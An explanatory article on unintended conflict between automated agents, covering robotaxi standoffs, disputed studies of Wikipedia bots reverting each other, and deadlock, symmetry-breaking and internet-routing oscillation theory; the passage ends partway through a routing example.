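# Conflict between automated agents in cybersecurity and autonomous driving

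## What conflict between automated agents is, and why it concerns cars and networks

Two driverless cars can block each other when they reach a junction at the same moment and each stops to let the other go first. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video that appears to show such a case. Two taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stand still while traffic builds up behind one of them, until one turns right. The newspaper could not establish when this happened and got no immediate answer from Waymo, so we can only infer from the video that each car was waiting for the other.

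A standoff of this sort is an example of bot-bot conflict, in which the actions of two or more automated agents block, undo or amplify each other without anyone intending it. An automated agent, or bot, is a program or machine that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each act. Software that drives a car and a program that repairs links in an online encyclopedia both fit this definition. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016), a study of the bots that edit Wikipedia, similarly defines a bot as a program that is "persistent, autonomous, and reactive".

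Bot-bot conflict is unintended, unlike an attack, in which someone builds one agent to harm another. A virus that disables a computer, for example, works as its author intended. Conflict also differs from collusion, in which agents cooperate where the public would rather they competed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of algorithmic collusion among German petrol retailers. A conflict also needs at least two agents, though a fault in a single agent can look much the same to a bystander. Weeks before Waymo opened its Miami service, one of its cars got stuck on the MacArthur Causeway and held up a line of at least a dozen vehicles, but the account in Miami New Times mentions no other automated car.

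The vocabulary in this field is not settled. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal but fail to work together, and reserve "conflict" for agents whose goals differ. Much of the bot-bot conflict on roads is miscoordination in their sense, even between cars with different owners, since both lose far more in a collision than either could gain by pushing ahead. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the same division to argue that common standards and good error handling can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion follow from what the agents stand to gain, and safety training does not reliably remove them. The argument is theoretical and concerns agents that maximise a utility function, and no measurements support it. If it holds, unintended conflict is the easiest of these problems to solve through engineering.

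Automated agents are prone to conflict on roads and networks because many agents with different owners share one resource there, and no person oversees each encounter. In *A-DRIVE*, a proposal for resolving standoffs between automated cars, Aoki and Rajkumar (2022) point out that human drivers get into the same standoffs and resolve them with traffic rules, social norms, words and gestures. A car without a driver has only what its programmers foresaw. Encounters between such cars are also becoming more common. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reported in the summer of 2026 that the company's fleet had quintupled to that size and covered 15 metropolitan areas. Five times as many cars in a single city make about 25 times as many possible pairs, though the real increase is probably smaller where a company also adds cities. On the internet, programs have always dealt mainly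 with other programs, and they respond within milliseconds, before an operator could step in.

### Five mechanisms

Conflict can start when agents have opposing instructions for the same object. Suppose one flatmate turns the heating up whenever the room is below 22 degrees, and another turns it down whenever it is above 19. They will keep reversing each other's changes, even though both are following their instructions perfectly. This is oscillation, the repeated switching between states that occurs when agents keep reacting to each other's last change. On Wikipedia, most of the mutual undoing took place between bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspect this was because those editions had slightly different naming rules.

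An agent can also act on outdated information. Suppose two people in a household each notice that the milk has run out, and each brings home a carton. If one had shopped before the other looked in the fridge, they would have bought only one. This is a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on the order in which concurrent processes happen to act. In a more harmful version found in software, a slow program overwrites a newer value with an old one. Such a fault can stay hidden for years, because the unlucky order of events may come up only once in a million runs.

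Another form of conflict is deadlock, a state in which each agent waits for another in a closed circle, so that none moves. Two cars may wait for each other, or car A may wait for B, B for C, and C for A. In an ordinary queue, by contrast, the vehicle at the front is free to go. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for provoking deadlocks in simulation, describes a car going straight that meets another turning left across its path. The first car's software detects the intended turn and stops the car to allow it, but the turning car has also stopped, so both wait even though neither has broken a rule.

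Aoki and Rajkumar trace most of their examples to small errors. Suppose that cars cross a junction in order of arrival and that two arrive almost together. If the position or clock of either car is slightly off, the software in each can rank its own car as the later arrival, so both give way. On a long single-track road, the cause is instead the limited range of sensors and radios, because two cars may enter from opposite ends before they can detect each other. Cheng and colleagues note that deadlocks can occur whether or not the cars communicate.

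Automated replies can trigger each other without end. When two colleagues are on holiday, for example, their out-of-office messages can answer each other all week. Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, found the same pattern between internet servers, where each server answers the other's error message with one of its own. The internet's old safeguard against circling traffic does not stop these loops. Each packet carries a counter that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, but every reply is a new packet with a new counter.

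The remaining mechanism is a disturbance that grows as it passes from agent to agent. One driver on a busy motorway brakes lightly, the next brakes a little harder, and half a kilometre back the traffic stops, although each driver reacted reasonably. If each car brakes 10% harder than the one ahead, the twentieth brakes about six times as hard as the first (1.1^19 ≈ 6.1). *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) links the same kind of reinforcing feedback to bubbles and crashes in financial markets.

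### Why tests of a single agent miss it

Developers normally test an agent by giving it a task and checking whether it does the task correctly. In all five mechanisms the agent does its task correctly, but the test doesn't include the other party to the conflict.

| Mechanism | What a test of one agent leaves out |
|---|---|
| Opposed instructions | An agent with the contrary instruction for the same object |
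| Outdated information | Another program that changes the data between reading and writing |
| Mutual waiting | Another agent that also gives way |
| Endless replies | A partner that answers errors with errors |
| Growing disturbances | A line long enough for small increases to add up |

In 2006 Mogul warned, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, that one cannot easily predict the behaviour of a complex system from the behaviour of its components. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use the theory of computation to reach a stricter conclusion. They find that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are each provably safe can still behave unsafely as a group. Their agents are language models with access to a computer, and "unsafe" means that an agent at some point asks to run a program from a dangerous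 class. This definition has little to do with braking distances, so the result is a warning for road vehicles but does not prove that the same holds for them.

Simulated test drives usually contain other traffic, but Cheng and colleagues found that most existing methods place only one automated car among background vehicles. Their formal description defines each background vehicle as a fixed list of positions, headings and speeds. Such a vehicle never gives way, so the automated car goes after it has passed and the two never deadlock. A few methods put several automated cars on the road together. One of these, DoppelTest, still aims to find the weaknesses of the individual vehicle, such as its responsibility for a violation, but in a deadlock between two correct drivers there may be no one at fault.

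Adding more automated cars to the test helps only in part, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Five cars with four possible manoeuvres each make 1,024 joint cases, even if the road layout and each car's starting time stay fixed. Deadlocks make up a small share of the possible cases. They are also hard to recognise from outside, since a stationary car looks the same whether it is waiting for another car or for a pedestrian.

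An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how two agents can fail together when each follows its own rules. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule that they pull over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both copies, which then chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers chose contrary rules, which made failure likely, and GPT-3.5 is a text model from several generations ago, not a driving system. Still, the comparison shows that the training that taught each copy its local rule also made the pair fail.

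Running identical software does not reliably prevent conflict either. Two copies of a program in mirror-image positions may well make the same decision, so both could end up waiting.

Carmakers may not regard this as pressing. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with practitioners at one long-established car company, who drew up twelve open questions about testing. Five of the practitioners then rated the questions for importance and urgency on a five-point scale. The question of how much testing is enough for "closed-loop, multi-agent driving" scored 2.80, tied with one other for the lowest score. The highest score, 4.40, went to questions about driving systems in which a single learned model turns sensor input into steering. Five raters at one firm cannot represent the whole industry, but their ranking is consistent with what Cheng's group found in the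 research literature.

### What a conflict can cost

A conflict is a safety failure if people are harmed or emergency services cannot get through. It is a security vulnerability if an outsider can trigger it on purpose. It is a loss of service if it only stops or slows traffic or data and nobody is hurt. Each classification needs its own evidence, because establishing one does not establish the others.

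The Miami Beach video shows a brief loss of service. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* appears to describe another, in which three Waymo cars blocked a street in December 2025, although the cars in that case seemed to have hit each other.

The error loops between servers are a vulnerability rather than a known case of harm. An attacker sends one server a single packet with a forged sender address, so that it appears to come from a second server. The first server replies to the second, and the two then keep replying to each other without the attacker. This is close to the line between conflict and attack, because the attacker sends the first message but the loop runs between two machines that nobody built to harm each other. CISPA's *Loop DoS* (2024), the announcement by the German research centre where the discoverers work, quotes one of them, Christian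 Rossow, as saying that as far as they knew nobody had yet carried out such an attack, though it would be easy.

Whether a deadlock between cars is a safety failure depends on who is stuck behind them. Cheng and colleagues call the avoidance of deadlock a "non-safety-critical" property. That is fair if the queue consists of commuters, but the same deadlock causes a safety failure if it holds up an ambulance. According to Entrepreneur, a US federal regulator wrote in July 2026 that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

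### Where the claim comes from

The claim that bot-bot conflict matters for safety comes from *Even Good Bots Fight*, a 2017 paper in *PLOS ONE*. Its abstract calls understanding what affects bot-bot interactions "crucial" for managing social media, for cyber-security and for designing autonomous vehicles. The paper's data are edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia during the encyclopedia's first decade, and include no vehicles or network attacks.

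*Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), an interview with two of the paper's authors, gives the reasoning meant to connect conflict between Wikipedia bots to cars and networks. Yasseri found the conflicts surprising because the bots followed the same rules and worked towards the same goal. Floridi concluded that without some framework of rules to promote collaboration, even good mechanisms do not ensure a good outcome. This is a reason to look for conflict elsewhere, but it does not show how often cars or servers interfere with each other, or what happens when they do.

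Other kinds of evidence have to supply that, and each has its limits. Wikipedia's edit histories record real conflicts, but ones that can do little harm. Theory can prove that correct agents may fail together, but not how often they do. Experiments with vehicles and with AI agents produce conflict under conditions that researchers chose. Incident reports come from public roads, but cover only the encounters that someone filmed or complained about. Scans of the internet count the servers that could enter a loop. Post-mortems, in which operators explain what caused an outage and what they will change, describe single failures in detail, but from the operator's side. Standards and design rules record which conflicts engineers thought worth preventing. The same questions apply to all of this evidence: did the conflict occur, how often, and what harm did it do?

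## Field data: Wikipedia's editing bots and the dispute over what they show

Wikipedia is a convenient place to study conflict between bots because its software stores every version of every article and the account that saved it. Tsvetkova and colleagues used these records to count how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions. Their data start with Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 and end between February 2010 and October 2011, depending on the language. Nine months after they published, Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the count on newer data and concluded that nearly all of these reversals were routine maintenance. The two teams counted the same kind of event but disagree about how to interpret it.

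### How the count works

Tsvetkova's group studied reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article and remove all later changes. Editors revert vandalism, but they also revert each other when they disagree. The researchers computed a short code from the full text of each version, so that identical texts gave identical codes. When a code reappeared, someone had undone all the edits in between. The researchers recorded who had restored the old text and who had made the first of the undone edits, and they treated the revert as a sign of disagreement between the two.

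Wikipedia requires a bot to have its own account, with a name that shows it is a bot, so the researchers used account names and an official list to find possible bots. They found 6,627, of which 1,549 remained after they checked the accounts' user pages.

They then followed each pair of accounts over time and measured latency, imbalance and reciprocity. Suppose that bots A and B revert each other five times, in the order A, B, A, A, B, with gaps of 1, 10, 100 and 10 days. Latency is the average of the base-10 logarithms of the gaps in seconds. Here it is 5.94, which corresponds to ten days. (The ordinary average would be about 30 days because of the one long gap.) Imbalance is the difference between the two bots' totals, divided by the number of reverts. A made three and B made two, so the imbalance is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Reciprocity is the share of steps from one revert to the next at which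 the reverting bot changes. It changes at three of the four steps, so the reciprocity is 3/4 = 0.75. If A had made all five reverts, the imbalance would be 1 and the reciprocity 0. Most pairs of human editors had this one-sided pattern.

### What Tsvetkova and colleagues found

Over the ten years, the average bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. The figure for bots was 185 in the Portuguese edition and 24 in the German one. Bots typically left about a month between successive reverts, while the gaps between people's reverts clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that bots are slower because they work through the encyclopedia systematically and must usually wait ten seconds between edits, while people use tools that alert them to changes in a few chosen articles. Some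 pairs of bots went on reverting each other for years.

Bots were more likely than people to revert each other in both directions. On English Wikipedia, this happened in 46% of bot pairs and 9% of human pairs. The researchers sorted all pairs with more than five reverts into four types. On English Wikipedia, the two types in which reverts went back and forth made up 52% of bot pairs and 42% of human pairs, a fairly small difference. One of the researchers' two statistical checks indicated that the data did not fall into clear groups, and they used the types only for comparison.

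The averages per bot are easy to misread because bots make far more edits than people. A table in the preprint by Tsvetkova and colleagues gives reverts as a share of edits. On English Wikipedia, the share was 0.2% between bots and 7.9% between people, so people reverted each other roughly 40 times as often per edit. Portuguese bots reverted each other nearly eight times as often as German bots when counted per bot, but only about 1.5 times as often per edit (0.6% against 0.4%).

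The researchers pointed this out, but some later accounts left it out. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the study, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), describes the 105 reverts as "three times the rate of human reverts". Bots made about 34 times as many reverts as humans per account, but far fewer per edit. A handbook chapter by one of the researchers, Yasseri's *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024), still puts the ratio of bot-bot reverts in the Portuguese edition at seven times that in the German edition, which matches the uncorrected counts.

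Tsvetkova's group interpreted these numbers as a failure of coordination. Reverts between bots increased from year to year, and the share of bot pairs that reverted each other did not fall, so the group inferred that owners had not become quicker at noticing conflicts. They thought the likely cause was that the volunteers running the bots had no formal way to coordinate.

"Even Good Bots Fight" acknowledges that reverts were a small proportion of what bots did, and that Wikipedia, where bots need approval, may not represent other places where bots meet. Most of the reverts involved links between language editions. In 2013 many editions moved these links to Wikidata, a shared database, and the researchers believed the move had ended the conflict.

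### Reverts without conflict

The claim surprised Geiger and Halfaker, who had each contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years. They looked up cases that the original researchers had mentioned in interviews. In one, Xqbot and DarknessBot had apparently clashed over relations between Japan and the United States.

The article on that subject has dozens of alternative titles, each a page that only forwards readers to the article. When somebody renames the article, these pages still point to its old name, which then forwards readers a second time. Several bots look for such double redirects and correct them. In February 2009 an editor put spaces around the dash in the article's title, and within five hours Xqbot had updated an alternative title to match. Seven months later another editor took the spaces out, and DarknessBot updated the page again. This restored the text from before Xqbot's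 edit, so it appears in the log as one bot reverting another. Yet both bots ran the same code and did what their owners wanted, and any disagreement was between the two editors over the spaces around the dash.

Links between language editions produce the same pattern. When an English article is renamed, bots in the other editions have to update their links to it, and they update them again if the name changes back. Notices on articles also produce it, since one bot adds a notice that a page is locked and another removes it when the lock expires.

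Counting reverts as conflict would make an approved cleanup the largest bot-bot conflict on record. Over 20 days in March 2013, outside the period that Tsvetkova's group studied, a bot named Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia to remove language links that Wikidata had made redundant. Its owner had described the task in advance to the Bot Approvals Group, the committee that decides what bots may do, and the group had discussed and approved it within two days.

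### How much of it was conflict

Geiger and Halfaker then collected all bot-bot reverts up to the end of 2016 in the English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Chinese and Japanese editions. They found 561,936 in articles. Half of these came more than 62 days after the edit they undid, and in 94% of cases the reverted bot never responded on the same page.

That last figure seems to contradict the earlier finding that nearly half of the bot pairs in English Wikipedia had reverted each other. The likely explanation is that Tsvetkova's group followed each pair across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker looked for replies on a single page, where a fight would take place. If Xqbot updates DarknessBot's work on one page and DarknessBot updates Xqbot's on another, the pair looks reciprocal even though neither bot has restored its own version.

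To sort so many reverts, they used the short summaries that bots leave with their edits. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to match the summaries to kinds of work, and checked the patterns by reading samples of the matched edits. The results for English articles follow.

| What the reverting bot was doing | Share of bot-bot reverts in English |
|---|---|
| Maintaining links between languages | 49.4% |
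| Fixing double redirects | 45.2% |
| Updating notices, categories and other routine work | 2.6% |
| Taking part in a fight that the researchers had identified | 1.4% |
| Not classified | 1.1% |
| Other edits with "revert" in the summary | 0.4% |

Only the reverts in the last three rows are candidates for conflict. They made up 3.5% of bot-bot reverts across all seven editions, so Geiger and Halfaker conclude that no more than 4% of the reverts were conflict. For a narrower estimate, they kept only the candidates in which the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on a page within 180 days. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5% of the total. Bot-bot reverts were themselves only 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles, so by this estimate roughly one bot edit in 20,000 to 40,000 was part of a conflict. Using the 4% figure, it would be one in 2,500 to 5,000.

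These estimates are uncertain. The 4% figure is for all seven editions together, and the same calculation gives 6.3% for Spanish alone, mostly because the patterns left more of its reverts unclassified. Of the 1,732 reverts in the narrower set that Geiger and Halfaker had traced to a known fight, 1,722 were in English, the language they both know best. They say they probably missed cases in other languages, though bots there may also have seldom fought. The narrower count gives about 0.9% for English alone. The 180-day limit also excludes slow conflicts, such as those between two bots with opposing rules that each visit a page once a year.

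The researchers were not neutral outsiders either, since Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and both had helped develop bots. But they published their data and code, so others can check the classification. Their case on the main question is much stronger than the opposing one, because even on Spanish Wikipedia about 94% of the reverts have an ordinary explanation.

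The same problem affects any attempt to count conflict from logs. A log records that one agent reversed another's change, but not whether anybody wanted it reversed, which is what separates conflict from maintenance. Counting can also miss conflict. A bot that removes only part of another's edit does not restore an earlier version of the text, so this method finds no revert. Two agents that wait for each other may leave no log entry, because neither acts.

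### Real fights between bots

The most intense conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found took place in July 2016. AnomieBOT had approval to repair broken references, and CyberBot II had approval to add archived copies where a reference pointed to a dead web page. Because of a bug, CyberBot II deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted the text again, and the cycle repeated, producing 41 reverts in four days on the article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations. In total, the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. Several editors complained to CyberBot II's owner, who switched the bot off, fixed the bug and explained what had gone wrong.

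AnomieBOT worked correctly throughout, but its repairs kept the loop going because each one gave the faulty bot, CyberBot II, something new to delete. The summaries in the log were no help, because CyberBot II continued to report that it was rescuing sources while it was deleting them.

Mathbot and FrescoBot repeatedly undid each other's edits, though neither had a bug. Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics every day, and it wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened such links because the repetition served no purpose, and Mathbot then restored the long form. They made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012, about one every three weeks, before somebody raised the matter and the developer changed the program. The conflict may have lasted that long because both forms look the same on the page,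 so readers would not have noticed the changes.

People can also cause a conflict between two bots by changing the instructions for only one of them. In August 2009, Wikipedia's editors decided to use a longer name for a category of Super Nintendo games. An administrator set Cydebot to move the articles there but forgot to remove a tag that made RussBot move them back. The bots briefly undid each other's edits until RussBot's owner, who was watching it closely, noticed.

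In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, other editors had already found and settled the problem. The two researchers argue that this matters more than whether conflicts occur. The evidence may be somewhat one-sided, because researchers can more easily recognise a conflict that someone has discussed.

### Later work by the original authors

Members of the original team have since described bot-bot reverts in two ways. In *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups of people and machines, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) write that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict" and are instead routine maintenance or a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners. This is close to what Geiger and Halfaker had found. Later that year, Yasseri returned to the original account in his chapter. He attributes the reverts to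 differing guidelines and instructions, and reports that pairs of bots reverted each other for years without anyone noticing. His reference list does not include Geiger and Halfaker, and neither text contains a point-by-point answer to their criticism.

### What carries over to roads and networks

The body of the original article never discusses the abstract's claim about cyber-security and autonomous vehicles. It mentions attack programs only as examples of malevolent bots, which the study did not examine.

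The press release from the Oxford Internet Institute nevertheless presents the findings as a warning to people who build such systems. Its only support is a remark by Yasseri that an automated car will drive differently on a German autobahn than in the hills of Tuscany. He made a similar comparison in a newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The comparison concerns one car in two places, so it is little evidence of what happens when two automated cars meet. Floridi was more careful in his interview with Yasseri, saying one may hope that the Wikipedia case is not evidence of what more complex systems will do.

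Wikipedia also has safeguards that roads and networks often lack. The English edition has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004, made up of bot developers and other editors. A bot's owner needs the group's permission for each task before the bot may edit articles. Any editor can complain to the owner, who can lose the approval by not responding. Any of the English edition's administrators, who numbered about 1,250 in 2017, can block a malfunctioning bot. These procedures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Tsvetkova's group that owners had no formal mechanism for coordination. Still, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II both had approval, so permission for each task did not guarantee that the tasks were compatible.

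Nobody approves a server before it joins the internet, and a driver stuck behind two stationary robotaxis cannot stop either of them from operating. Neither setting has a shared record of what happened. Geiger and Halfaker could correct the earlier reading because Wikipedia's public records show both sides of every encounter, whereas the reporters in Miami Beach had a 21-second video. A company can log everything that happens on its own network, but if its server gets into a loop with someone else's, its logs show only its own side.

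The greatest difference is that a Wikipedia edit can be undone. Restoring an old version of an article repairs nearly all the damage, though not for readers who already saw the wrong text. A network operator can often restore an earlier setting but cannot give customers back their lost hours of service, and a collision cannot be reversed. Cars and servers also react within seconds or milliseconds, while the typical pair of Wikipedia bots left a month for someone to step in.

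For these reasons, neither Wikipedia's low rate of conflict nor the early reports of bots fighting for years is a good guide to the risk of conflict on roads. The causes of the real fights apply more easily to other systems. On any network, a repair program can keep giving a faulty program more work to do, and an operator can update one of two controllers and forget the other.

The fights also suggest a simple alarm that goes off when the same two agents reverse each other on the same object more than twice. Only about 1.5% of the bot-bot reverts in Geiger and Halfaker's data belonged to such a sequence. Judging by the pace of the two longest fights, the alarm would have caught CyberBot II within a day and Mathbot within a few months.

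## Theory: how agents that each work correctly can fail together

The fights between Wikipedia's bots had fixable causes, such as the bug in CyberBot II. Mathematical work on computers, robots, internet routing and lines of cars explains why agents without such faults can still block or disturb each other. The theory also gives conditions that rule out each kind of failure.

### Deadlock

Programs on one computer can block each other much as cars do at a junction. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) describes two programs that share a disk and a file. One is updating the file and needs the disk to continue. The other controls the disk but is waiting for the updated file. Neither can continue, even though the computer has the resources each one needs.

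Such a deadlock requires four conditions at once. Only one agent can use a resource at a time (mutual exclusion). An agent keeps what it has while it waits for more (hold and wait). Nothing can take a resource from an agent that holds it (no preemption). The agents form a circle in which each holds a resource that the next one needs (circular wait).

Coffman and colleagues note that cars can meet all four conditions, and they draw four cars blocking each other around a square. The same can happen inside a four-way stop. If four cars arrive together, one from each direction, and all are going straight on, each has to cross two quarters of the junction. If they all pull out at once, each enters its first quarter and is blocked by the car in the next.

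| Car coming from | Occupies | Needs next | Waits for the car from |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | South-east | North-east | East |
| East | North-east | North-west | North |
| North | North-west | South-west | West |
| West | South-west | South-east | South |

The first and last columns give the wait-for graph, which has an arrow from each agent to the agent it waits for. Here the arrows form a cycle, South → East → North → West → South, so no car can move. Without the car from the west, the south-western quarter would be free, and the cars from the north, east and south could leave in that order.

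Cheng and colleagues use this graph to define deadlock in their simulated tests. They draw an arrow from car i to car j if i is waiting for j to move, and count a deadlock if the arrows form a circle at any moment. Their definition therefore includes standoffs that the cars later resolve themselves, as the two in Miami Beach did. Coffman and colleagues use the word more strictly, for programs that cannot continue unless something outside them intervenes.

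A circle of waiting programs proves a deadlock only if each resource is unique. Suppose program A holds the disk and wants a printer, while program B holds a printer and wants the disk. If a third program is using a second, identical printer and needs nothing else, it will eventually finish. A can then take that printer and later release the disk to B. To detect deadlock when some resources are identical, Coffman and colleagues look for a program that needs no more than the free resources, assume that it finishes and releases everything it holds, and repeat until they find no more such programs. Any programs left are deadlocked.

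Deadlock can become inevitable while every agent is still moving. At the junction, this happens when the fourth car crosses its stop line, because each car then holds a quarter of the junction that another will need. To avoid deadlock, a car therefore has to check more than whether the space directly ahead is free.

Removing any one of the four conditions prevents deadlock. Mutual exclusion cannot be removed at the junction, since two cars cannot occupy the same spot, but Coffman and colleagues describe a method for removing each of the other three. One method is for an agent to request everything it needs at once. A car would then enter the junction only when both of its quarters are free, though one may stand empty while the car waits for the other. Another is for an agent that cannot get its next resource to give up what it already holds. This works better for a processor, which can save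 its work and resume later, than for a car, which can reverse only if nobody is behind it.

The remaining method is to number the resources and have every agent claim them in increasing order. If the quarters are numbered 1 (south-east), 2 (north-east), 3 (north-west) and 4 (south-west), three of the cars already move from a lower number to a higher one. The car from the west needs 4 and then 1, so it must claim 1 before it enters. While the car from the south holds 1, the car from the west waits behind its line, leaving quarter 4 empty. The car from the north can then drive on, and the others follow in turn.

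Such a rule protects only agents that follow it. In OS/360, a 1960s operating system, one component claimed storage, devices and data for each step of a job in a fixed order, which prevented some deadlocks between steps. But programs could also claim resources through another facility that imposed no order, so they could still end up waiting for each other in a circle.

The rules for human drivers have a similar gap. Drivers at a four-way stop normally go in order of arrival, so no circle forms. In many places, drivers who arrive together must let the car on their right go first. This works for two cars on adjacent roads, but when four arrive together, each has a car on its right, and the rule produces the same circle as in the table before any car has entered the junction.

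### Identical agents and incompatible habits

The rule fails there because all four drivers are in the same position, so it tells each of them to do the same thing. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a simpler example. Two robots stand between a charging bay on the left and another on the right. Each bay has room for one robot, and the robots must choose at the same moment without communicating.

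Suppose two robots must go in different directions, one left and one right, and both run the same deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. If they face the same situation, they will both go left or both go right, and fail the task. A better deterministic program cannot solve this if both robots run it.

The argument assumes that the robots have identical programs and identical views, use no randomness and choose simultaneously. It also matters only when the agents need to take different roles. Two cars that meet on a wide road can both keep right, but in a narrow passage with one waiting place, one has to pull in while the other drives through.

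Agents of different designs can avoid this symmetry and still fail. Suppose one manufacturer's cars always give way to a car coming uphill, and another's always give way to a car coming downhill. Each convention works within its own fleet. When cars from the two fleets meet on a hill, both wait half the time and both go the other half.

Qi and colleagues simulated such encounters in a narrow passage where either car could let the other through, and compared four strategies. The first always aims for outcome A, in which one particular car gives way, and the second always aims for outcome B, in which the other does. The third lets the car closer to the passage go first, and the fourth is the researchers' own method. The table gives the percentage of successful encounters in 100 runs of each pairing.

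| Car 1 / Car 2 | Always A | Always B | Closer car first | Opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Always B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Closer car first | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two cars that both followed the "closer car first" rule still failed in 24 runs. In those runs, they were about equally far from the passage, so noise and delay led them to identify different cars as the closer one. Aoki and Rajkumar described the same weakness in cars that cross a junction in order of arrival.

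The simplest way to break a tie is by identity, for example by letting the car with the lower serial number go first. Both cars must know the numbers and apply the same rule, which is easier to arrange within a company than between competitors. A fixed order can waste time. Qi and colleagues simulated two robot arms that sort cubes across a shared table. When one arm always had priority, the other sometimes waited for it even though it could not move. The arms completed the task in 11 of 20 trials with this rule, compared with 3 without coordination.

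The robots could instead each toss a coin to choose a bay, and they would choose different bays half the time. If they toss again after every failure, they need two rounds on average, and the probability that they are still stuck after ten rounds is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. But no number of rounds guarantees success, and on a road a failed round could mean that both cars pull out. Qi and colleagues warn that methods based on random disturbances may break safety limits.

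Their own method lets each agent keep both options open until the other's behaviour favours one. Each agent has a number z, which the researchers call its opinion. In the charging example, a positive opinion means one bay and a negative opinion the other. The first robot's opinion changes at the rate

dz₁/dt = −3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂)),

and the second robot uses the same formula with the two opinions swapped. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero, and the second pushes it away from the other robot's opinion.

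Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of d, the difference between the two opinions. Near zero, tanh(x) is about equal to x, so this rate is −3d + 18d = 15d, and a small difference grows tenfold about every 0.15 units of time. The opinions end up near +1 and −1, which sends the robots to different bays. If one robot has a fixed preference, its opinion doesn't change, and the adaptive robot takes the other bay. The robots need no radio link, because each estimates the other's opinion from how the other moves.

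If the two opinions are exactly equal, however, they stay equal, so the proof covers almost every starting point, but not all. The method relies on small differences between the agents. Sensor noise will usually supply them, although the same noise made the "closer car first" rule fail.

The method succeeded in every trial that Qi and colleagues report, including 20 with the robot arms and 200 in which a car merged from a ramp. All the trials were simulated, and the proof has demanding assumptions. Both agents must know which joint outcomes are acceptable, and the other agent must be willing to take part in one. Opinions must also settle before the agents act, and each agent must estimate the other's opinion accurately enough.

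The proof covers only two agents with two options, so its guarantee doesn't extend to four cars at a four-way stop. The researchers also ran a simulation in which all ten cars reached their destinations, but they assumed that each car met only one other at a time.

Qi and colleagues suggest that symmetry explains real cases in which cars from the same company blocked each other, and they cite two news videos. The explanation is plausible, but videos don't show how the software chose each car's actions, and two cars on a street are rarely in exactly the same situation. Confirming the explanation would require the companies' logs.

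### Oscillation in internet routing

The two robots only need to agree on one of the good outcomes available to them, but in internet routing there may be no outcome that all the agents would stick to.

The internet consists of many independently run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach and by what route. Each network ranks the routes it receives by its own criteria, such as cost, usually without consulting others. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) models this as a mathematical problem. Every network has a list of acceptable routes to one destination, in order of preference. It can use a route through a neighbour only if the neighbour is using the rest of that route. A solution gives every network the best route available, given the routes its neighbours are using,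 so none switches to another route.

Griffin and colleagues call one example without a solution BAD GADGET. Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan (2005), in *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence*, give a version with three networks. Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to destination 0, but each would rather go through one neighbour:

- Network 1 prefers the route 1-3-0 to 1-0.
- Network 2 prefers 2-1-0 to 2-0.
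- Network 3 prefers 3-2-0 to 3-0.

They accept no other routes. Suppose that networks 1 and 3 start with their direct links while network 2 goes through network 1.

| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
| 1 | Network 1 sees that 3 is using its direct link, and switches to go through 3 | 1-3-0 | 2-1-0 (broken) | 3-0 |
| 2 | Network 2 has lost its route through 1 and falls back on its direct link | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
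| 3 | Network 3 can now go through 2 | 1-3-0 (broken) | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 4 | Network 1 falls back on its direct link | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 5 | Network 2 can go through 1 again | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-2-0 (broken) |
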